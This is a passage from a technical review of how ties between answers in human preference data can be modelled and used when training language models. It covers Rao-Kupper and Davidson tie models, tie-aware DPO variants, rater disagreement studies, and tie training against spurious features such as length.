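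A single tie button avoids this problem but still mixes different reasons for not choosing. Saravanan and colleagues show that one "neither" label reveals only the total share of ties and incomparable pairs, while separate buttons reveal the share of each, provided raters use them as intended. They also show that asking the same raters twice with a tie button is enough to find $\mu$, $\tau$ and $u$. Asking twice also shows whether some raters consistently press "neither" more than others, and whether those raters have different preferences.

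### How people disagree in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) studied individual labels from two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored every answer from 1 to 5, so a preference is a difference between two scores. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

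The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of disagreements respectively, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

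Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible for length and formatting, but neither analysis used repeated questions, so the data cannot show that the preferences last. A rater who chose the long answer about necklaces might have chosen the short one a week later. MultiPref had a tie button, so its labels show how often raters saw no winner.

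The study also trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and measured how strongly they favored one answer over the other on 500 test pairs. For the kind of model that predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, the average gap between the two answers was 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most declared a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. The model therefore favored one answer nearly as strongly when raters were deeply split as when they agreed.

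Part of the reason is that these labels combined the raters' opinions, hiding how divided they were. A majority vote, for instance, gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result the same label. Training a Bradley-Terry model on every rater's label instead made it less confident. On MultiPref, its average probability for the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on tied pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues report that models trained this way still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones.

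These averages exaggerate confidence somewhat, because a model's probability for its own preferred answer can never be below 50%, so random errors always push the average up. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But no Bradley-Terry model can distinguish an even split from a tie. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, which can represent disagreement. These models were better at separating diverging pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

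### How much a tie reveals about the reward gap

So far the question has been what raters think of a pair. A separate question is how precisely their labels measure the reward gap $d$. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. If each judgment carries information $I$, then $n$ judgments estimate the gap with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so doubling the information has the same effect as doubling the number of judgments. The formula is

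$$I(d) = \sum_k \frac{P_k'(d)^2}{P_k(d)}$$

where $P_k(d)$ is the probability of label $k$ and $P_k'(d)$ is how fast that probability changes with the gap. A label is informative if its probability changes quickly.

The figures below were calculated for this report. They assume that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu=3$, so that equal options tie half the time, and that the developer already knows the tie threshold. The number of judgments includes ties that the developer later drops. In the last column, judges cannot declare a tie and choose by even the slightest difference they perceive, as in Bradley-Terry.

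| Reward gap $d$ | Ternary labels | Ties dropped | Ties settled by coin | Forced choice, judges follow their leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

When the gap between A and B is zero, dropping ties loses no information. A tie is just as likely when A leads by a small amount as when B does, so it doesn't indicate which is better. Settling ties by coin flip is worse than dropping them in this case, because it adds random votes to the real ones and halves the information.

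At a gap of 2, whether a pair tied provides most of the information about the gap's size. The chance of a tie falls from 42% at a gap of 1 to 25% at a gap of 2 and 5% at a gap of 4, so the share of ties is a good measure of the gap. Of the 0.208 of Fisher information per judgment in the table, 0.145 comes from whether the pair tied and 0.063 from who won when it did not. With 100 judgments, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.22 with ternary labels and 0.40 with ties dropped. A developer who drops ties would need about 330 judgments to reach a standard error of 0.22.

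Even breaking ties by coin flip beats dropping them at this gap. The coin flip gives half of the ties to the weaker option, which raises that option's share of the labels from 4% to 17% and makes the share depend partly on how often judges see a tie. But the developer can use that dependence only if the threshold is known. If it is unknown and there is only one pair, ternary labels still carry 0.11 at a gap of 2, while the other two treatments of ties cannot separate the gap from the threshold. In a real dataset, many pairs can help estimate a shared threshold, so the loss should be smaller if raters share one.

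At a gap of zero, ternary labels carry slightly more information than forced choices, even when judges follow their leaning, because the tie button removes the votes with the weakest perceived difference and so makes the remaining votes more reliable. Under Rao-Kupper, this advantage holds only if equal options tie less than about 62% of the time. For the cautious rater described earlier, who declares a tie on 91% of equal pairs, the information in ternary labels is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for forced choices.

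We again set Davidson's model so that equal options tie half the time ($\nu=1$ in Chen and colleagues' notation, $\nu=2$ in versions without the factor of 2). At a gap of zero, the information is 0.125 with or without ties. At a gap of 2, dropping ties reduces it from 0.098 to 0.064, a smaller loss than under Rao-Kupper. In both models, ties reveal little about which of two nearly equal options is better, but much more about the size of a moderate gap.

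### Does dropping ties waste information?

The usual argument for three-outcome models such as Rao-Kupper is that ignoring ties throws away information. By contrast, Lee discards ties in his work on evaluation budgets and calls this the best case for detecting a difference between two models, because a three-outcome model "can only reduce the effective information per judgment".

Lee's claim is true if we count only the judgments kept after ties are removed. At a gap of zero, each of these carries 0.56 in the example above, twice as much as the average ternary label. But the developer has also paid for the ties, and Lee's general statement is wrong if the budget includes every judgment collected. On that count, a correct three-outcome model can never do worse than dropping ties, because anyone with ternary labels can ignore the ties.

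The error matters little for Lee's question, which is whether one model is better than another when the two are close. Ties carry almost no information in that case, so his sample sizes only need adjusting for the judgments that end in a tie. In his example, an evaluator needs 731 judgments with a winner. If 21% of judgments are ties, the typical rate he finds for close pairs, the evaluator has to collect about 930 judgments in total.

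Lee also tested other ways of counting ties, though none was a three-outcome probability model. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the margin at the low end of his sample from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the estimated number of judgments needed from 186 to 300. Most of this increase seems to come from the formula, which assumes that every vote is worth either 0 or 1. Half votes shrink the margin but also vary less, and with the right variance they need about as many judgments as dropping ties does, roughly 235 including the ties. The figure of 300 is a better fit for breaking ties by coin flip, which adds noise.

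Keeping ties therefore matters for measuring how much better one option is, but dropping them loses little information about which of two close options is better. Both conclusions assume that ties come from small differences between the options, not from raters who could not evaluate them.

### Can binary labels beat graded ones?

More detailed labels do not always produce better rankings. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, compared graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "strongly better", with binary versions of the same labels, which keep only the winner. They proved that, with enough comparisons, the binary labels recover the correct ranking more reliably.

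The proof concerns a simple counting method. With binary labels, an option's score is its wins minus its losses. Graded labels give a strong win more points than a slight one, for instance 2 instead of 1. Xu and colleagues showed that as the number of comparisons grows, the chance of a wrong ranking falls faster with binary labels than with graded ones, and the ratio of the first chance to the second approaches zero.

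The model has no ties, so the result does not show that forced choices are better than ternary labels. Including ties in this kind of count would also not change which option has the higher total if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

The result also depends on the strong assumption that the reward gap affects who wins but not by how much. Once A has won, a strong win is equally likely whether A is slightly or far better. The grade therefore contains no information about the gap, and adding it to the score only adds noise. In basketball, this would mean that a team's average winning margin is no larger against weak opponents than against equal ones. A method that used the correct probability model would ignore the grades and do exactly as well as with binary labels.

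Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball scores, film ratings and the UltraFeedback dataset, where large differences are rarer than small ones. This pattern does not show that the size of a win is unrelated to the gap, because large wins would also be rare if they depended on the gap and most gaps were small.

Counting the grades moderately increases the number of comparisons needed for close pairs. In two of the paper's simulated settings, with four grades for each side, the formulas imply that graded labels need about 22% and 28% more comparisons to be as reliable as binary ones.

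The answer changes if grades depend on the gap, as in the ordinal regression model above. Suppose judges cannot declare a tie, and call a win "strong" when they perceive a difference above 1.5 and "slight" otherwise. If the developer knows this threshold, a graded label carries more information than a binary one: 0.31 versus 0.25 at a gap of zero, and 0.25 versus 0.105 at a gap of 2 (again an original calculation). As with ties, the extra detail helps most in measuring the size of a moderate gap.

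## Training on tied pairs: losses, gradients and results

Ties carry information about the size of a reward gap, but developers of language models usually discard it before training. Some filter out pairs of similar answers, as Meta did for Llama 3. Others build their datasets in ways that rarely include close pairs. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, who sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the two that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. *GroupDPO* (2026) says developers typically pick one positive and one negative answer from each set and discard the rest. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which make six pairs, so a developer who keeps one pair per prompt loses the other five.

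Ties are common in preference data when nobody filters them out. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs. In one public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, users declared a tie in 29.4% of comparisons. Even in the binary version of UltraFeedback, 12.1% of pairs are ties.

### What a win and a tie do to the reward gap

Three methods add a tie model to DPO. Chen and colleagues built DPO-RK on the Rao-Kupper model and DPO-D on Davidson's. Guo and colleagues built TODO (tie-rank oriented direct preference optimization) on a model with a new name but the same formulas as Rao-Kupper, so TODO and DPO-RK are the same loss with different thresholds. Chen and colleagues set the threshold, α, to 1.10, which makes equal options tie half the time. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5, which lowers that rate to 24%.

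The dataset marks each pair as a win or a tie, and the loss has a term for each. In DPO-RK and TODO, the loss for a win by A is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, which is the DPO loss with α subtracted from the gap. The loss for a tie is

$$-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-d-\alpha)-\log(e^{2\alpha}-1)$$

and it is lowest at $d=0$.

A training step on one pair adjusts the model's weights to make A more probable and B less probable, or the reverse. The strength of the adjustment is β times a factor, here called the push, that depends only on the gap and the label. A positive push raises A's lead over B, and a negative push lowers it.

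| Method | Push from a win by A | Push from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-d)$ | No tie label |
| DPO-RK and TODO | $\sigma(\alpha-d)$ | $\sigma(\alpha-d)-\sigma(\alpha+d)$ |
| DPO-D | $\dfrac{e^{-d}+\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}$ | The push from a win, minus ½ |

With Chen and colleagues' settings, the formulas give these values:

| Reward gap $d$ | DPO, win | DPO-RK, win | DPO-D, win | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, tie |
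|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

A win label keeps raising the gap even past α, but with a weakening push. At $d=\alpha$, the push from a win under DPO-RK is 0.5, the same as plain DPO's at a gap of zero. A tie label has no effect at a gap of zero and pulls the two rewards together more strongly the further apart they are. If half the labels on a pair are wins for A and half are ties, the pushes balance at a gap of 1.27 under DPO-RK and 2.20 under DPO-D.

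Plain DPO has no tie label, so it treats a tied pair as a win for the listed winner. Guo and colleagues point out that it keeps updating the model even at $d=0$. Its gradient weight there is 0.5, whereas the tie losses have zero gradient.

Apart from a constant, the Rao-Kupper tie loss is the sum of the losses for a win by A and a win by B, so a tie has the same effect on training as listing the pair twice, once with each winner. In DPO-D, the logarithm turns the square root in Davidson's tie formula into a factor of one half, so a tie has the same effect as one half-weight label for each side.

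Christiano and colleagues did something close to this in 2017 with the ordinary two-outcome loss. At a gap of 2, half labels in plain DPO would give a push of −0.38, between DPO-D's −0.23 and DPO-RK's −0.67. A developer could therefore get much of the same pull toward zero without a new probability model. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post, also proposes random or two-way labels on tied pairs, but its aim is to make models rely less on irrelevant features.

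### Adding ties to plain DPO

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the industry practice of dropping ties makes sense. They used Chinese-to-English translation, French-to-English translation, and summarization of Reddit posts.

The translation experiments started from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. Sampled translations of each sentence were scored with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The two closest in score formed the tied pair, and the best and worst formed the clear pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. When plain DPO needed a winner in a tied pair, the translation with the slightly higher score was used.

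Tied pairs were harder to identify for summarization because every pair in the dataset already had a labeled winner, with no indication of which pairs were close. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs using DPO, then relabeled the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each post as a tie. This relabeled about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the dataset. Some of these may be pairs that the model could not evaluate well.

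They then trained with plain DPO on the clear pairs alone and on the clear and tied pairs together, repeating each run for a range of β values. They compared each run's performance with its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the trained model's answers, so it is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the model moves away from the starting model.

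On all three tasks, the best plain DPO system was trained on clear pairs alone, and the systems trained with ties did worse at nearly every level of divergence. Dropping ties is therefore sensible for a developer who uses plain DPO and must name a winner in every pair.

The gradient weights help explain why training on tied pairs did harm. Chen and colleagues followed the Chinese training runs at β = 0.7 and found that the gap on tied pairs barely grew. This would be expected if there is no pattern in which of two near-equal translations scores higher, because the updates from different pairs would then mostly cancel. But a pair whose gap stays near zero keeps a gradient weight of 0.5, while a clear pair whose gap has reached 2.4 has a weight of only 0.08. As training goes on, a growing share of each update therefore comes from arbitrary labels. The gaps on clear pairs also grew much less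 than they did without ties.

### Why ties keep a policy close to its starting point

The runs with ties ended at lower KL divergence than the runs without them. Chen and colleagues call this regularization and explain it with a formula for the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If raters prefer A with probability $\gamma$, that policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

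With $\gamma=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 5.4. For a tied pair with $\gamma=0.5$, the multiplier is 1, so training should leave the odds unchanged.

This account fits the size of the effect, which was pronounced in translation, where half of the training pairs were ties, and weaker in summarization, where far fewer were. TODO's experiments offer some independent support. With no ties in the UltraFeedback data, training diverged at α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, but with 20% ties it finished at both settings. On Chatbot Arena data, however, training diverged at α = 1.2 with or without ties.

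The loss on a tied pair depends only on the gap, so if training makes both answers ten times less probable, the gap stays at zero and so does the gradient. Ties therefore directly protect only the relative odds of the two answers. Any protection for their overall probability has to come from how the network generalizes. The formula also assumes that raters prefer each answer half the time, but the plain DPO runs gave each tied pair one fixed winner, so it applies to those runs only to the extent that the arbitrary labels cancel out.

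### Matching DPO at a smaller divergence

When Chen and colleagues trained with DPO-RK and DPO-D on the same clear and tied pairs, the loss in performance disappeared. Both methods roughly matched the best performance of plain DPO on clear pairs, at a smaller KL divergence. They also performed better than plain DPO at a given divergence. This result is more useful than the smaller divergence alone, which a developer can always get by raising β.

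The comparison covers plain DPO with and without ties and the two new losses with ties, but it leaves out two useful treatments. The first is plain DPO with half labels on the tied pairs. Since a Davidson tie works as half a label for each side, this would be the natural test of whether the three-outcome model itself matters. The second is DPO-RK trained on clear pairs only, which Chen and colleagues note would be the same as an existing method, ODPO (DPO with an offset), with a fixed offset. Without this second treatment, readers cannot separate the effect of the ties from the effect of subtracting α on every win.

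### Can the trained model recognize a tie?

The tie models also turn a policy into a three-way classifier. The developer computes the implicit reward gap between two answers and returns the most probable of the three outcomes. With Chen and colleagues' settings, the classifier declares a tie when the gap is smaller than 0.85 under Rao-Kupper, or 1.39 under Davidson.

They tested this on unseen Chinese sentences, with equal numbers of clear and tied pairs built as before. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy. Its last two columns give the mean reward gap and its standard deviation.

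| Training | Rao-Kupper classifier (all / clear / tied) | Davidson classifier (all / clear / tied) | Gap, clear pairs | Gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1 / 87.1 / 33.1% | 65.3 / 84.4 / 46.3% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 67.0 / 72.0 / 62.1% | 71.0 / 59.1 / 82.8% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 73.1 / 74.5 / 71.7% | – | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
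| DPO-D, clear and tied | – | 73.8 / 79.6 / 67.9% | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After DPO training on clear pairs only, the model gave one of the two answers a chance of winning close to 100% on most tied pairs. The average gap on tied pairs was close to zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled. Someone who used this model to choose between two equally good translations would usually see a strong preference for one of them.

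Training on ties improved the separation between clear and tied pairs as well as shrinking the gaps overall. After plain DPO, the typical size of a gap (its root mean square) was 14.5 on clear pairs and 13.2 on tied pairs. After DPO-RK, the sizes were 5.2 and 1.3. Chen and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, and it may have been too narrow for plain DPO's larger gaps, but widening it enough to catch most ties would probably also catch most clear wins.

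The rise in overall accuracy from 60.1% to 73.1% depends on how many ties the test contains. DPO-RK gained 38.6 points on tied pairs but lost 12.6 on clear ones. In a test set with 15% ties, with both classifiers unchanged, plain DPO would score 79% and DPO-RK 74%. Their scores would be equal at about 25% ties, which is more than in UltraFeedback and a little less than in Chatbot Arena. DPO-D would match plain DPO at about 18%. When ties are rare, a developer could lower ν to trade accuracy on tied pairs for accuracy on clear ones, so these figures are a better reason to set ν to suit the data than to use plain DPO.

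The clear test pairs were also unusually easy to tell from the tied ones, because the clear pairs were the best and worst of many samples and the tied pairs were the closest two. The test set had no pairs of moderate difference, which are common in ordinary datasets and much harder to classify as a win or a tie.

With TODO's lower threshold of α = 0.5, two equal answers each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time, so a tie is never the most probable outcome, whatever the gap. A tie can be the most probable outcome only if α is above about 0.69. A policy trained with TODO at its recommended setting will therefore never declare a tie if the rule is to choose the most probable outcome, even though it has learned from ties. It can still report a probability for a tie, and a developer could set a separate cut-off on that probability.

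### Ties between correct answers and between conflicting metrics

The 2025 version of Chen and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS, added experiments in which ties have a clearer meaning. One used GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems. According to their conference slides, the model generated eight solutions to each problem, and if all eight were correct, two picked at random became a tied pair. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, already solved 70.9% of the test problems.

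The two solutions in each of these ties are truly equal, at least in their final answers. The ties come from problems that ordinary preference training ignores, because a clear pair needs one right and one wrong solution. Chen and colleagues report that the new losses beat plain DPO and attribute this to "higher preservation of correctness". That fits the account of regularization above, since training on the harder problems may damage solutions the model already gets right, and ties on the easier ones discourage changes to those solutions. However, two correct solutions can differ in clarity or length, and a tie label trains the model to ignore those differences too.

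The other addition was a Chinese-to-English experiment in which two translations counted as tied if quality metrics disagreed on which was better. The slides report better performance than plain DPO on all metrics when each method uses its best of five β values. These ties are closer to incomparability than to equality, since one translation might be more fluent and the other more accurate. Treating such pairs as equal appears to have done no harm, possibly because following one metric's ranking would have taught the model to improve on that metric while getting worse on another.

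The published abstract reports better performance on translation and mathematics, a stronger claim than the 2024 preprint's finding of equal performance at smaller divergence. The tied pairs changed between the two versions. The source of the ties probably matters at least as much as the choice between Rao-Kupper and Davidson, which performed about equally well in the 2024 experiments.

### How much of TODO's gain comes from the margin

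Guo and colleagues tested TODO on chatbot answers. They drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs were ties. They trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, for three passes through each set. On 1,500 held-out pairs without ties, and on RewardBench, TODO generally identified the better answer more often than DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a GPT-4 model grades out of ten, TODO scored higher than DPO for both models at every share of ties.

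TODO also beat DPO when the training set had no ties, where the two differ only in the margin α that TODO subtracts from the gap. At any given gap, the margin increases the gradient from every win label. If A gets 70% of the labels on a pair and B gets 30%, plain DPO settles at a gap of 0.85, while TODO with α = 0.5 and no ties settles at 1.09. The Rao-Kupper model assigns some probability to ties, so training it on data without them exaggerates the gaps. Larger gaps do not necessarily help the model choose the right winner.

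A second set of experiments with Mistral-7B can separate the effect of the margin from that of the ties. These experiments include human-labeled data from Chatbot Arena and several values of α. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model picked the better answer.

| Training data | Accuracy: DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | TODO, α = 0.5 | MT-Bench: DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | TODO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
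| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40 | 77.20 | 77.33 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.73 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00 | 76.40 | 76.87 | 5.55 | 5.96 | 5.91 |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.47 | 76.80 | 77.53 | 5.50 | 5.52 | 5.69 |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.33 | 78.47 | 77.87 | 5.71 | 5.83 | 5.78 |

When the training set contains no ties, the margin has no consistent effect. TODO outperforms DPO in five of the eight comparisons and does worse in three, with an average advantage in accuracy of about 0.3 points. When the training set includes ties, TODO's accuracy is higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.1 points. So on these measures, most of TODO's advantage over DPO comes from handling tied pairs better, and little from α.

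That advantage is over a version of DPO that has to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner. Developers usually drop tied pairs instead. Compared with DPO trained without ties, TODO trained with ties at α = 0.1 had the same accuracy on UltraFeedback (76.40) and scored one point higher on Chatbot Arena. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, scored higher than both on UltraFeedback (77.80) without using ties.

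The design is a little unfair to ties, however, because the UltraFeedback sets have a fixed size. The set with 20% ties has 16,000 clear pairs, while the set without ties has 20,000. A real developer would choose between training on 16,000 clear pairs and training on the same pairs plus 4,000 ties. Chen and colleagues came closer to this choice by adding ties to an unchanged set of clear pairs.

Some of the differences are probably noise. One point of accuracy on 1,500 pairs is only 15 pairs. On UltraFeedback without ties, the MT-Bench score fell from 5.85 to 5.44 when α rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Such a small change in the margin should hardly matter, yet the drop is larger than most of the differences between methods. The two sets of experiments also disagree. For Mistral without ties, TODO beat DPO on MT-Bench in the main experiments but lost by 0.09 in the table. This may be because the graders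 were different. GPT-4 Turbo graded the main experiments, while Guo and colleagues name GPT-4o as the grader for their tests of α, which include the TODO scores in the table.

Guo and colleagues also tested the trained models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The largest gain in the paper came from training Mistral without ties, where DPO averaged 66.2% and TODO 71.0%. But DPO's averages at 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% ties were 66.2%, 70.6%, 70.8% and 65.6%. It is hard to see why a few ties would help DPO by more than four points when Chen and colleagues found that ties hurt it. Unstable training seems a better explanation for TODO's gain than any benefit of its margin. For Llama 3, TODO's advantage without ties was only 0.3 points, and its best average at any share of ties, 71.13%, was barely above the 71.06% that the model scored before preference training.

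The reasoning behind the choice of α is weak. Guo and colleagues chose it so that the initial loss would be at most 1.0 on a win and 1.5 on a tie, which leaves a range of about 0.45 to 0.54. But the tie loss contains the constant $-\log(e^{2\alpha}-1)$, which changes the reported loss without affecting any update, so the limit on the tie loss has no bearing on what the model learns. They also argue that a large α makes the gradient vanish, but the gradient for a win grows with α. At a gap of zero, its size rises from 0.62 at α = 0.5 to 0.77 at α = 1.2. Overly strong updates are a more likely cause of the divergence they saw at high α. Their main practical finding, that values from 0.1 to 0.5 give similar accuracy, still holds.

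All of these experiments used models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, and most used ties that a metric or a model had assigned. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users declared the ties themselves. Adding ties from Chatbot Arena raised TODO's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 points at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, whereas adding ties from UltraFeedback lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3 points at the same settings. Human ties may be more informative than equal GPT-4 scores, perhaps because rounding can make two scores equal. This explanation is only tentative, because each setting has a single reported training run. A developer who already has human ties could test it by training on the same clear pairs with the ties dropped, with the ties given half labels, and with the ties included through a three-outcome loss, using several random seeds for each.

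## Using ties to stop a model learning irrelevant features

Most of the experiments on tied pairs tested models on data that resembled their training data, but ties may help more when the data changes after training. If the longer answers in a preference dataset also tend to be better, a model trained on it may learn to value length as well as quality, and nobody will notice until it judges long, bad answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how preference training gives weight to such features, and how pairs of equally good answers can remove much of that weight.

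A "causal" feature affects how good an answer is, while a "spurious" feature only correlates with quality in the training data. Simpler names for these are "relevant" and "irrelevant". Length, formatting and agreement with the user's opinions are typical irrelevant features.

### How an irrelevant feature gains weight

The theory represents each answer as a list of numbers, one per feature. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training changes only the weights. For a labeled pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since training began. The reward gap is then $\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$.

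While reward gaps stay well below 1, a straight line is a good approximation to the gradient of the DPO loss. With unlimited data, training then settles at the weights that satisfy

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$, or how far winners exceed losers on each feature on average. (It is unrelated to the average lean of raters, which had the same symbol.) The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the average squared differences on each feature, and the other entries measure how closely the differences on two features go together. A least-squares regression with a target reward gap of 2 between every winner and loser would find the same weights. Any feature that helps fit this target gets some weight, even if it is unrelated to quality.

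With one relevant feature, $c$, and one irrelevant feature, $s$, the irrelevant weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - (\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc})\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2/\Sigma_{cc}}$$

Moya and colleagues identify two routes by which this weight can arise:

- **Mean bias:** winners have more of the irrelevant feature on average, so $\mu_s$ is not zero. The effect starts with the first training step, when the gradient is proportional to $\mu$.
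- **Correlation leakage:** the two features go together, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ is not zero, and some of the weight meant for the relevant feature leaks into the irrelevant one. This can happen even when $\mu_s$ is zero.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let quality be the relevant feature and length the irrelevant one, with $\beta=1$ and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

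The weights are 0.93 for quality and 0.13 for length. Given the correlation between the two features, an average lead of 0.5 in quality should come with a lead of 0.25 in length. The actual lead in length is 0.3, and length gets its weight from the extra 0.05.

### Can this happen with correct labels?

If the lead in length were exactly 0.25, the two routes would cancel and length would get no weight. The theorem allows for such coincidences because it shows only that the irrelevant weight is nonzero "generically", meaning for all but a vanishingly small share of the possible values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

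In one of the exceptions, the two routes cancel exactly, and not by coincidence, because the labels depend only on quality and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. The routes also cancel, even without the straight-line approximation, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards that depend only on the relevant features. DPO with unlimited data then recovers the raters' own weights, which are zero for every irrelevant feature.

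Correct labels can still lead to weight on an irrelevant feature when the relationship between quality and length varies across pairs. Suppose the better answer is always longer by 1, but leads in quality by 1 in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half. Even though every label is correct, the equation gives quality a weight of 0 and length a weight of 2, because only length predicts a constant reward gap perfectly. The resulting gap of 2 is too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact DPO loss also raises the weight on length at every step. A model may also rely on length because quality is harder to read from the text. The theorem therefore shows that correct labels are not enough to prevent the problem, but it does not show that the problem is unavoidable.

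A weight on an irrelevant feature does no harm while the correlation lasts. If the correlation disappears after deployment, the feature adds noise to the model's judgments, and if it reverses, the feature pushes them toward the wrong answer. Moya and colleagues split the resulting loss into an estimation error and an error from the shift in conditions. More training data reduces only the estimation error, because additional pairs from the same source just give a more accurate estimate of the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

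### What the ties change

Tie training adds pairs of answers that are equal in true value but differ in irrelevant features. Each pair either gets a randomly chosen winner or appears twice, once with each answer as the winner. These are binary labels used in the ordinary DPO loss, so the method needs no tie label, tie threshold or comparator that can output a tie.

The two answers in such a pair have the same relevant features, so the pair adds nothing to $\Sigma_{cc}$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$. The random labels make the average difference zero, so these pairs add nothing to $\mu$ either. They increase only $\Sigma_{ss}$, which appears only in the denominator of the formula for $\theta_s$, so the irrelevant weight shrinks. Adding ties also reduces the share of ordinary pairs, but this scales their contributions to $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ equally and cancels out.

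In the example, ties that add 1 to $\Sigma_{ss}$ reduce the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.06. The weight on quality rises from 0.93 to 0.97, closer to the 1.00 it would have if length were not a feature. A developer could get this effect with as many ties as ordinary pairs if the differences in length are as large as in the ordinary pairs, or with a quarter as many ties if the differences are twice as large.

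The labels do have to be balanced, because ties that always favored the longer answer would increase $\mu_s$.

The theorem that guarantees the reduction has several conditions:

- The features are fixed, and reward gaps stay small.
- The ties match exactly on the relevant features, and their labels are random.
- No feature's differences are an exact combination of the others'.
- The ties do not strengthen the overall pull towards the irrelevant features through the correlations among features.

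With a single irrelevant feature, the last condition always holds, because ties leave the numerator of the formula unchanged. With several, the theorem guarantees that their combined contribution to the reward gaps shrinks, but the weight on one of them could still rise. The bound on harm after deployment covers the worst shift of a given size, so a particular shift could do more harm with ties than without them.

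For a policy trained with DPO, $\theta$ measures the change from the starting model. Ties therefore pull the policy back towards the starting model's preferences, and would not remove any bias that model already had towards long answers. A separately trained reward model usually has no starting preferences, and in the theory its irrelevant weights shrink towards zero.

### Tests on linear models and neural networks

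Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with five relevant and five irrelevant features. If $f$ is the share of ties in the training set, and $v$ is the average squared irrelevant difference in the ties relative to ordinary pairs, the theory predicts that ties multiply the irrelevant weights by at most

$$\frac{1-f}{1-f+fv}$$

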